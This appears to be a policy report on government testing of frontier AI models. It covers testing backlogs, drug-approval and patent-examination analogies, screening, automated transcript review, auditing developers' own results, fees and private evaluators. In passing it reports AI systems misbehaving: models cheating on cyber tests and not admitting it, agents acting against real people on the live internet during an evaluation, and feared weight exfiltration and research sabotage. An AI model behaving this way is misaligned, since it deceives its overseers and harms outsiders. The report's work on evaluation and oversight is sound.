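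CAISI's workload in those weeks gives some indication of its capacity. Between mid-June and early July it was testing Fable's safeguards and GPT-5.6, and on 8 July it completed its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A centre with at most a few dozen staff handled these three jobs in about three weeks, with no reported queue. OpenAI's engineers were available to help, and Anthropic promised to assign staff to future government tests and provide computing power. It is not known how thorough the GPT-5.6 and Fable tests were, so CAISI may have kept up only by testing less thoroughly.

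In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished. This suggests that US reviews could still hold up other work after the framework was in place. Officials have not said whether the agencies were short of staff, waiting for a decision or insisting on going first. Knowing when testers got access to each model, when they reported their results and when officials made their decision would help to explain the request. The government has published none of these dates for GPT-5.6, Astra or Argon.

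## Would a backlog delay releases or weaken the tests?

A backlog delays releases if developers have to wait for the test, and it weakens the tests if they don't. The earlier queueing example, with 15 models a year and tests that average three weeks, illustrates how large each effect could be. In the last two rows of the table, developers release every model 30 days after handing it over, and the testers still finish every test in order of arrival.

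| | One team | Two teams sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a result, if releases wait for it | 22 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| Models released before their test is finished, if releases go ahead after 30 days | 83% | 32% |
| Models released before their test has begun, if releases go ahead after 30 days | 71% | 5% |

With one team, the government would have to either hold models for five months on average or test most of them after launch. Adding a team reduces both problems, while changing the rule reduces one only by worsening the other. Most of the remaining 32% is due to long tests rather than waiting.

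### Who pays for a delay

If every model were four weeks late, users would always have models four weeks older than necessary, but each model would still get its full time on the market. Delaying only one model would do more harm to its developer, because rivals could launch in the meantime. Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon after about seven weeks, so a model that waited five months could be out of date and worth little by its release.

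If a release is delayed, people who defend computer networks may leave flaws open that they could have fixed with a model as good at finding vulnerabilities as Claude Mythos Preview. The delay does the most damage when attackers already have a comparable model, for example one with published weights. It does less if only the developer has one, because attackers can't use it either.

Smaller developers have less money to cover their expenses while they wait. A company that spent $10 million a month and had only one model to sell would spend about $51 million during a 22-week wait, before the model earned anything. Google could cover the same cost from its other businesses. Large companies can also help move a review forward, as OpenAI did when it sent technical experts to Washington during the GPT-5.6 review.

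A country may also lose part of its lead over rivals that don't wait. In CAISI's assessment, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 roughly matched an OpenAI model that was six months older. If six months is a fair measure of the American lead, holding every American model for 30 days would use up a sixth of it, and 22 weeks would use up most of it. The lead in research would shrink by less than this lead in products people can buy, because American companies would keep developing their next models during the wait.

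Developers can also keep using a model internally while its release is on hold, so a delay doesn't stop every risk. For example, a release rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A long queue could even increase a developer's advantage, because its researchers could use a model that competitors and independent safety researchers couldn't.

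### What drug user fees bought

The United States has already had a similar backlog in drug approvals. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so a shortage of reviewers delays its release. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) describes how a lack of federal money in the late 1980s contributed to a backlog of applications.

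The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews. In return, the agency agreed to aim to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to ten, and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority drugs are those the agency expects to improve significantly on existing treatments.

Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues calculated the time from a company's first application to approval for all 1,355 new drugs the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022.

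| Period | Median time to approval |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1992, before the law | 26.6 months |
| 1992 to 1997 | 18.5 months |
| 1997 to 2002 | 12.2 months |
| 2002 to 2007 | 10.0 months |
| 2007 to 2012 | 10.0 months |
| 2012 to 2017 | 10.6 months |
| 2017 to 2022 | 8.1 months |

The fees mainly paid for staff. Between 1993 and 2001, the FDA committed $825 million of fee money to reviews, and its review staff grew from about 1,300 to about 2,300, according to *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress.

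Approval times were already falling before the law, so the fees don't explain the whole improvement. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, used data on 662 approvals to estimate that, without the law, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 months in 2002. The actual 2002 figure was 14.2 months, so the law accounted for about six of the ten months saved. Most of its effect came in the first five years.

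The money did not speed up every kind of review. GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose from about 13 to 20 months between 1998 and 2001. Approval times for biologics (medicines that come from living organisms, such as vaccines) varied between 12 and 32 months with no clear trend.

The law also set a target for how quickly the FDA answered companies, and the agency could meet it by sending a list of problems to fix instead of an approval. Berndt and colleagues found that only 14% of standard drugs won approval within 12 months under the first version of the law, even though the agency was generally meeting its review goals. An AI testing body could likewise promise to report within 30 days without promising that the model would be fit for release by then.

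The FDA had to keep up its own spending on drug reviews to collect the fees, and the share of its budget for food, medical devices and other work shrank. GAO also found that reviewers had more work and that the renewed law might be contributing to less training and more resignations. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later observed that the agency had used its added staff mostly to shorten reviews, rather than to do the full range of work that drug safety requires.

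Company fees covered 7% of the cost of drug reviews in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Critics worry that this dependence could affect the impartiality of FDA scientists. The companies also help decide how fast reviews should be, because they renegotiate the performance goals with the FDA every five years. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) describes the latest proposal, which the FDA released in August for fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

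A similar fee could pay for AI testing. By 2025 the FDA was charging $4.3 million for an application with clinical data, as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released frontier models in 2026 at a rate of about 20 a year. A $4.3 million fee for each one would roughly cover the $84 million cost of the equipped American centre that IFP proposed.

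But the centre would depend on three companies, while the FDA collects fees from a whole industry. Anthropic released half of the 18 models, so it would have paid about half of the budget. A fee of this size could also keep small developers out. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, has called for lower fees partly for that reason. The law already lets the agency waive or reduce the fee for a small company's first application.

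### Was the extra speed worth it?

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) provides the best evidence that delay can be harmful. It estimated that the fee law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. That is at least two and a half times its highest estimate of the harm, which was 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The harm estimate is a maximum because it assumes that the law caused every withdrawal and that no patient benefited from any of the withdrawn drugs.

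That estimate of harm is based on withdrawn drugs, but a drug can injure people and stay on the market. Mary Olson of Tulane University studied these injuries in 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. She counted the serious reactions that doctors and patients reported in each drug's first two years and adjusted for factors including how widely people used the drug and how novel it was. According to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths from them.

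The two results are compatible, because faster reviews could have injured more people and still saved more years of life than they took away. Olson said that the added risk had to be weighed against a drug's benefits. Her study can't prove that the speed caused the injuries, because the drugs the FDA reviewed fastest may have been riskier in ways that her data didn't capture.

The case for speed is weaker for AI than for drugs in one respect, because most people waiting for a new model can use the previous one, while a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment. The exception is a model that can do something important that no available model can, such as finding a whole class of software flaws.

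Whether some delay is worthwhile depends on what testers can find in the extra time. Suppose each extra week of testing costs $100 million in lost use, and a serious attack aided by the model would cause $20 billion in damage. The extra week would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of such an attack by more than 0.5 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, but when the potential damage is very large, even a small reduction in the probability of an attack could justify several weeks of testing.

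The argument for delay supports longer tests rather than a backlog, because a week in a queue would cost the same $100 million without producing any test results. The developer might use the week for its own testing, as OpenAI did during the GPT-5.6 preview, but it could do that without a queue.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

If the FDA's goals led reviewers to rush, drugs approved shortly before a deadline should have more safety problems later. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the agency approved close to its deadlines with other drugs, and counted how many later had severe safety problems, meaning that the drug had to carry a "black box" warning, the most prominent safety warning on a label, or left the market.

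The original study found severe problems with 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA then pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records were also missing many, and published his raw data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The FDA said it had not yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

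The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The gap between the percentages is still large, but a few disputed cases could change it noticeably. The correction alone lowered their ratio from almost five to three.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first examined whether the deadlines had changed when the FDA made its decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth, and it dropped sharply after the deadline. Before the fee law, the approval rate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

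They then followed 337 drugs after approval. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Safety alerts were also more common, but the difference in how often companies stopped selling a form of the drug was not statistically significant.

The deadline might not be the cause, because reviewers might need the full time for drugs they already have doubts about, and those drugs could cause more problems even without a deadline. The researchers allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also got similar results when they compared drugs approved before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage before the law. This makes the objection less convincing, but an observational study can't rule it out. *Factors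 influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a later review of the research, treats the result as a potential link.

The 2012 study also suggests, based on data from the FDA's advisory committees, that deadlines may have done harm by cutting short the last stage of a review, when officials discuss warnings and how to communicate risks. An AI testing body could do similar harm, even if it ran every planned experiment, by skimping on the checking, reporting and retesting that follow.

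### Patent examiners with half the time

The US Patent Office provides evidence from many more decisions. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time an examiner gets for each application by about 10–15%. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses these cuts to study what happens when the same person has less time for the same kind of work.

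They analysed more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012, and staff records they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The office generally assigns applications at random within a technical field, so newly promoted examiners don't receive systematically better inventions. Some pay rises don't change the time allowance, which helped the researchers separate the effect of time from other effects of promotion. They also adjusted for examiners' years of experience.

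As patent examiners' time per application fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious. Judging obviousness takes a lot of time because the examiner may have to piece together several earlier sources.

The extra patents seem to have been weaker. After promotions that gave examiners less time per application, inventors granted American patents were less likely to obtain patents for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. This evidence is indirect, since a foreign office can also be wrong. Calling the extra patents invalid also assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. And promotion could change an examiner's behaviour in ways that the comparison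 with other pay rises doesn't capture.

Patent law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless she can explain why the invention doesn't qualify, so running out of time favours the applicant. AI tests have a similar bias, because testers who stop early tend to underestimate what a model can do. But unlike a patent examiner, a testing body can list the tests it didn't finish and say how much confidence the results deserve.

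### How far the comparison with AI goes

Government AI testers at CAISI and UK AISI run many of their own experiments, while drug reviewers at the FDA mostly examine evidence that companies have already gathered in clinical trials. A shortage of time may lead FDA staff to read that evidence less carefully, but it may prevent AI testers from producing some of their evidence at all.

The AI tests also have no agreed pass mark. The FDA has to decide whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, and a rushed decision can be plainly wrong. CAISI and UK AISI make no such decision, so time pressure would lead to missing or uncertain findings. Outsiders would find this harder to notice, because they can count withdrawn drugs but not the abilities a tester would have found with another week.

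There are also too few AI models to repeat the drug studies. At their 2026 rate, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need about 16 years to release as many frontier models as the 314 drugs in the corrected 2008 study. By then, the tests and models would have changed too much for the comparison to mean much. Just two or three years of records could show whether tests were getting shorter, but probably not whether the shorter tests had caused harm.

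The FDA's timetable would be far too slow for AI. The agency aims to review standard drugs within ten months, about six times as long as Gemini 4 Argon was Google's leading model. When models are replaced this quickly, delays cost developers more, but people also use a badly tested model for less time. That doesn't help much if the next model has the same weakness, or if an attacker needs only a few days.

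A developer can change or withdraw a model after release much more easily than a company can change a drug, as OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent and the shutdown of Fable 5 showed. This is a good reason to allow earlier release of models that customers can use only through the developer's service. It doesn't apply to models with published weights, which the developer can't recall. A later repair also can't undo an earlier attack.

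These differences make the drug and patent studies a poor guide to how much harm a rushed AI test would do, but their evidence about how people work under time pressure is more likely to apply to AI testing. In both agencies, trained specialists seem to have become less thorough when they had less time, even though their formal standards stayed the same. AI testers may have more freedom than either group to choose what to leave out, because nobody has defined a complete test.

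### Default rules for an unfinished test

A government can decide in advance what happens if testers haven't finished by the deadline. It has three basic rules to choose from, and each creates different incentives for developers and testers.

| Rule at the deadline | Likely effect on the developer | Likely effect on the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | Gains if testers get late or slow access | Runs the quickest and most important tests first |
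| Automatic hold | Gains from early access and cooperation, or from keeping the model out of the programme | Has little reason to stop testing |
| Limited release | Can earn some money during the test | Can finish the test with less pressure |

Automatic release gives developers a firm date and stops a slow agency from holding back a model indefinitely. The US framework of 2026 is closest to this rule on paper, since it allows up to 30 days of government access and requires no licence. But the developer controls the testers' connection to the model. It can make the test less thorough and still meet the deadline by limiting that connection or by waiting until the third week to provide a version without safeguards.

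The FDA can partly avoid this problem by refusing to accept an application that is too incomplete to review. An AI testing body could likewise start its 30 days only when it has the model versions it asked for and a fast enough connection to them. It could also have the right to one short extension if an early test finds something serious.

Automatic release also makes a shortage of testers easy to ignore. Every model comes out on time, so developers have no reason to ask for a larger testing body, and Congress hears few complaints. By contrast, drug companies lost sales while they waited in the FDA's queue, so they accepted fees in exchange for faster reviews.

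An automatic hold gives developers a reason to want more testers, hand over models early and fix problems quickly. But some would try to avoid the rule, for example by describing a new model as an update or keeping it for internal use. Officials could also help a favoured company by moving its model up the queue.

Testers would have a reason of their own to be slow. Berndt and colleagues describe a long-standing argument that FDA staff worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one, because Congress can punish them for a bad approval and the harm from a delay is harder to see. AI testers would be in a similar position. If a model they cleared helped someone attack a hospital, people would blame them by name, but few would know what they had lost from a month's delay.

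A deadline for the testers can counter this, but the drug studies show the risk. The FDA already has an automatic hold, since companies can't sell a drug without its approval, yet its approvals still clustered before the deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted that no law required the agency to meet them. The pressure was largely financial. According to Carpenter and colleagues, missing the goals could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. That loss would have been quick and easy to measure, while the damage from a poor decision might take years to appear.

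A hold therefore keeps tests thorough only if the testers can finish late without losing their budget. The FDA's 90% goal leaves some room for this, because one review in ten can run late. With 20 frontier models a year, the same goal would let an AI testing body finish two tests late. Separate goals for speed and completeness would be safer, because the body couldn't meet one by giving up the other.

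Limited release can reduce both harms, because defenders and other selected users get the model while testing continues. It also gives the developer some income, though probably more from large customers than from small ones. The main difficulty, as with the GPT-5.6 preview, is that approving customers one at a time can create another queue.

The government could instead let everyone use an untested model with its most dangerous functions blocked, through an arrangement like Anthropic's paired Fable and Mythos models. This works only if the blocks are reliable, so testers would have to examine them first and measure the model's full abilities later, since that takes longer. It wouldn't work for published weights, because users could try to remove the blocks.

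A limited release would also need its own end date. Otherwise, a model could stay restricted for months while the testers moved on to newer ones, and the large customers who already had access would have little reason to complain.

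## Could a government test fewer models, or test each one faster?

A government that can't hire testers fast enough can reduce their workload. It can test fewer models, start testing earlier, automate more of the work, or check the developer's own tests instead of repeating them. Most of these measures save staff time but raise the risk of missing something. Charging developers a fee would instead pay for more testers.

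### Choosing models by computing power, ability or use

The simplest rule for choosing which models to test uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute a model will need, so testers could plan months ahead.

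A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and forecasts about 165 by the end of 2028. For 10²⁶, the number would rise from two to about 81. A moving threshold, set to include every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover 14 to 16 models a year, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. That would stop the workload from growing but wouldn't cut it much, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone released 18 frontier models in eleven months of 2026.

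Compute is also an unreliable sign of danger. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a frontier-level model below the compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and letting a model use more computing power each time it answers. It supports compute thresholds only as a first screen. Developers report their own compute figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on them in any of the three jurisdictions it examined.

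A threshold for measured ability, like the US one for cyber abilities, is closer to what governments worry about. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets the threshold, so this rule can reduce the number of in-depth tests but not initial ones. A low threshold can even add work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That would probably include the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and many of the smaller models released in 2026.

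Choosing tests by a model's intended use works best for specialised versions. Testers could examine GPT-6 Cyber for hacking and GPT-6 Rosalind for biology, and skip the other tests if they had already examined the model each is based on. This approach is much less useful for general-purpose models, because nobody knows in advance what customers will do with them.

Any threshold will put some models on the wrong side, because risk rises gradually. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that people disagree about whether an unnecessary audit is worse than too little scrutiny of a dangerous model. A testing body with few staff will be tempted to set the threshold high, which would increase the number of dangerous models it misses.

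### A quick screen before the full test

A government can instead give every model a short test and reserve the full test for models with worrying results, much as UK AISI planned in 2024. Suppose 20 models arrive in a year, the short test takes one week and the full test takes six. If a quarter of the models need the full test, the workload falls from 120 weeks of testing to 50.

| | Full tests for all 20 | Screen, then five full tests |
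|---|---|---|
| Screening | – | 20 weeks |
| Full tests | 120 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Total | 120 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Share of two teams' time | 115% | 48% |

Two teams would fall further behind every year without the screen. If they used it and models arrived at random, a model would wait less than a week on average for a free team. A single team using the screen would have 50 weeks of work a year, keeping it busy 96% of the time, and the average wait would be more than a year.

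Missing a dangerous model can cost far more than the screen saves. Suppose four of the 20 models have a dangerous ability that a full test would find, and the screen has an 80% chance of catching each one. It would miss an average of 0.8 dangerous models a year, with a 59% chance of missing at least one in any year. If each miss adds a 1% chance of an attack causing $20 billion in damage, the expected cost is $160 million a year. The screen saves 70 weeks of testing, which is worth only about $6 million for a team of ten, based on the $456,000 per employee a year that IFP's costing implies.

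On these figures, a government that could hire more testers should test every model in full, provided that developers fix what the tests find. The screen makes sense if the government can't hire more testers in time, or if releases have to wait for results. If lost use costs $100 million a week, as assumed earlier, avoiding 70 weeks of delay would be worth $7 billion.

A narrow screen will miss some dangers however low its threshold. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted repeated attempts to get round their safeguards. A screen of factual questions alone would have rated those models as about equally risky, so a screen should also include a short attack on the safeguards.

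Testers can estimate how much a screen misses by running it on models they have already tested in full. Fully testing one randomly chosen model that passed the screen would be less informative. In the example, 15 models pass each year and an average of 0.8 of those 15 are dangerous, so one random check has only about a 5% chance of finding a dangerous one.

### Lighter tests for updates

When a developer updates a model that has already been tested, testers can limit the new test to what has changed. If the developer changed only a filter, testers can repeat only the safeguard tests. Filter changes can matter a great deal, since Jin and colleagues found that filters outside the models silently dropped as many as 78.6% of requests. If the developer trained the model further, testers can rerun the automated ability tests and do a full test only if a score rises unexpectedly above the old one.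 If five updates a year each took one week to test instead of six weeks, testers would save 25 weeks.

Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a full examination. If a rise of five points over the previous version on a hacking test triggers one, five updates that each add three points will raise the score by 15 points without an examination. Testers can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version they examined in full.

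A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's results can depend heavily on how many tokens it may use and how often it can revise its work. New tools or a much larger token limit should therefore count as an update. The government also needs its own definition of an update, because a developer could call a new model an update to avoid full testing.

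### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release comes too late. In a post on X reported by Axios, he wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He thinks a capable model whose aims differ from its developer's will already do harm during training or the company's own tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which Hobbhahn co-wrote, describes companies' internal use of their own models as a key source of both benefits and risks.

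The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, supports part of this argument. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) described more serious possibilities, such as agents that sabotage AI research or copy their own weights out of the company.

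*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and warns that a misaligned AI in charge of all AI research would be in a very strong position, and that a government that waited until the AI's public release would probably be too late to intervene. This is a forecast about more powerful systems than those in the 2026 cases.

Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, compares testing during training with chip manufacturing. A factory that measures a chip at every step can find a failed step while there is still time to act. He thinks his team should have worked inside and alongside the AI companies, but it lacked the funding and access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

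Starting earlier gives testers a longer window without delaying the release. If a six-week test starts eight weeks before the planned launch, the results arrive two weeks before it. Testers can use an unfinished version to work out how to elicit the model's abilities, then use the last weeks to check what has changed.

Testers would also save time if they kept permanent accounts and a working connection to each developer's systems, instead of setting these up for every model. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. If setup took one of those days, avoiding it would increase the testing time from two days to three.

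The total work would probably rise, however. Testing 20 models for a week at each of three points in training takes 60 weeks, compared with 20 weeks for a single one-week test of each model before release. Developers may abandon some of those models or change them so much that the early results no longer apply, and testers would still have to check the final versions. Placing two people inside each of the five companies with American agreements would take ten people from a centre that has a few dozen at most. Testers who worked beside a company's staff every day might also become less willing to criticise them.

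Security is the other main objection. Each outside connection to an unreleased model gives thieves another possible way to steal it, and an early version may have few safeguards. Government testers can also lose control of a test, as UK AISI did in an incident that led it to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

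If the government tests a model inside the developer's own systems, it doesn't need a copy of the weights, but it has to rely on the developer's containment. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, monitoring and tighter isolation would help, but he didn't think they would solve the basic problem of containing a system much smarter than the people who built the container.

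### Automating the tests

Much of the software behind a test is already reusable. In June 2026, UK AISI announced it was publishing parts of its evaluation software beyond the Inspect framework.

Reading the results can take much longer than producing them. Pilditch and colleagues analysed a test in which an AI agent had to complete a machine-learning research project. The agent called on helper agents 79 times, and together they produced about 13 million tokens in a single run. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 16 working weeks to read it all.

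Testers can't skip this reading, because cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder reported that all five models in a UK AISI study tried to cheat on cyber tests, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% over 475 runs per model. UK AISI found that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

Refusals have the opposite effect. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at UK AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, describes a hacking test with unexpectedly low scores. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that models had declined important steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of the refusals because models phrased them in different ways.

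Reading a small random sample of transcripts often isn't enough to find cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, someone who reads 20 transcripts has an 82% chance of seeing no cheating at all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the centre uses AI to read every transcript. Three AI reviewers each get the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat, some examples and the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the system combines the ratings. People then checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

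AI graders agree well with people on simple judgements. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two human reviewers independently judged whether AI agents had behaved safely in 216 runs, and agreed on 210 of them. The AI grader gave the same verdict on 202 of those 210, or 96%.

Results are less consistent when grading is harder. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders' scores with experts' scores on essays, biology and harmful requests. The simplest method, giving the AI a single marking scheme, worked best. On essays, its average error was three percentage points lower than non-expert human graders'. On biology answers, the difference was not statistically significant. The AI cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. Each comparison included only three human graders. The study used models such as GPT-4.1, so current models may do better.

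Matching expert judgements of danger is a harder test for an AI grader. In the *FUSE* study, the grader ranked the models' responses in roughly the same order as three experts did, with correlations of 0.78 for resistance to attack and 0.63 for harmful content (1 would be a perfect match). But its scores were higher than theirs, by 24 and 18 points respectively on a 100-point scale. A testing body could use a grader like this to decide which models to examine first, but it would need new expert scores to correct the grader's scores before using them to decide whether a model had crossed a fixed danger line.

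Using several AI judges reduces random mistakes, but they can all make the same error. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between AI judges doesn't show they are right. Jin and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured their own answers, which is a good reason not to let a developer's model grade itself.

AI can help build new tests too, if experts guide it. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (May 2026), from AWS AI Labs, found that coding assistants without specialist guidance produced evaluation code that ran only 30% of the time. With instructions and reusable code from evaluation experts, the share of evaluations that ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt rose from 17.5% to 65%. Newer models probably need less help.

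People still have to decide which dangers matter, check AI graders against experts, settle unclear cases and take responsibility for the findings, which limits how much time automation can save. If grading and reading take half of a six-week test and software cuts that time by 80%, the test still takes 3.6 weeks. Twenty full tests would then take 72 weeks instead of 120, which is too much for one team in a year but manageable for two.

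### Checking the developer's own results

Developers already run many of the tests a government would want. A testing body could ask for their full results, transcripts and settings, then rerun a random sample of the tests. CAISI did something similar on a small scale when it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2.

A fairly small sample can reveal widespread errors. If 5% of a developer's 1,000 results are wrong, repeating 60 chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 45%. The testers should choose the sample after the developer has submitted everything, so the developer can't take special care with those results.

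Transcripts help testers find problems that scores alone don't show. CAISI explains in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had given models internet access on a set of software tasks while other evaluators had not. It discovered this by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts. Without them, it might have compared scores from two different versions of the test.

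An audit can't find an ability that the developer never looked for. If the developer used weak prompts, a government that repeated its tests with those prompts would get the same low scores and wrongly conclude that they were accurate. The developer could also run a test several times and submit only the most reassuring result. To reduce these risks, the government could require the developer to submit its test plan in advance and record every run. It should also use its own methods to draw out the model's abilities on the most dangerous tasks, and add some secret tasks.

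Auditing therefore works best for routine automated tests, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise. It could free government specialists to search for new attacks on safeguards, work that a developer's own test results cannot replace.

### Charging developers a fee

Fees could pay for more testers, though they wouldn't reduce the number of tests. IFP's $84 million budget, divided by 20 models a year, comes to $4.2 million per model. That is about 9% less than the US application fee for a new drug with clinical data, which FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists as $4,600,753 for fiscal year 2027.

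Developers could fairly object to paying the full amount, because IFP's budget also covers work such as advising the government and shaping international standards. Building and running evaluations accounts for only about $1.9 million per model, excluding overheads, computing and support staff.

Relying only on a fee per test would make the centre's income unstable. If developers released 15 models instead of 20, the centre would lose $21 million but still have to pay most of its staff. The FDA has reduced this problem by raising only 20% of its drug fee revenue from applications and 80% from annual charges on approved drugs, according to the Federal Register. With the same split, an AI developer would pay $840,000 for each new model, and annual charges on models in use would raise another $67.2 million. If releases then fell to 15, the centre would lose only $4.2 million.

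The design of the fee could also change what developers submit. The FDA charges no application fee for a supplement, which is a request to change a drug it has already approved. If an AI testing body also charged nothing for updates, developers would have another reason to describe a new model as an update. The body could reduce the fee for developers that couldn't afford it, as the FDA can when a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation.

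A larger concern is that the centre would depend on the companies that pay it. User fees supply about half of the FDA's annual budget, according to RAPS, and an AI centre funded entirely by fees would depend on them even more. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body funded by the AI companies, and Taylor objects that this would put the measurement "inside the institutions being measured." A government centre would be more independent, but it might still hesitate to anger a company that supplied half of its income.

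Congress could limit that pressure by fixing the fee in law, making it payable whatever the test found, and paying the core staff from general taxation. It would also have to make the payment compulsory, because an AI developer, unlike a drug company, could avoid a $4.2 million charge for a voluntary test by refusing it. An annual levy on all large developers would remove the incentive to refuse, because a company would owe the same amount whether or not it submitted its models.

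## Could approved private evaluators do the testing?

Private organisations could take over much of the testing if a government approved them and checked their work. Apollo Research, Irregular and METR already evaluate frontier models for developers. By December 2026, two proposed US laws, a think-tank proposal and a voluntary agreement all included a role for outside evaluators. The four differ most in who chooses the evaluator and whether anyone repeats its work.

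### Delegation and accreditation step by step

Delegation means that a public body lets someone else perform tests for which it stays responsible. Accreditation is formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and independent enough to do a defined kind of test. A government can use one without the other, for example by hiring a firm that has no accreditation. A full arrangement has to settle six things:

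1. Someone sets the test. If the government writes the tasks, it can compare results from different evaluators. If evaluators write their own, they can update them sooner.
2. Someone approves the evaluator after examining its staff, methods and business ties to developers.
3. Someone chooses the evaluator for each job and pays it. A developer that does both can take its business elsewhere after a harsh report.
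4. The evaluator reports to the developer, the government, the public or some combination of them.
5. Someone decides whether the results should delay, restrict or stop a release.
6. Someone checks the evaluator, for example by repeating some of its tests, and withdraws approval if the work is poor.

The table shows how the four American plans settle them.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Federal research centres | White House Accord |
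|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the test | Evaluator, in a plan the government approves | Evaluator | National Security Agency, with outside assessors | Not specified |
| Approves the evaluator | Commerce Department | Nobody: evaluators certify themselves | Defense Department | Nobody |
| Chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer | Government | Developer |
| Sees the results | Government and developer, with a redacted public version | Commerce Department, at least for imminent dangers | Federal agencies | Company's board committee |
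| Can stop a model | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Nobody, under the June order | Developer |
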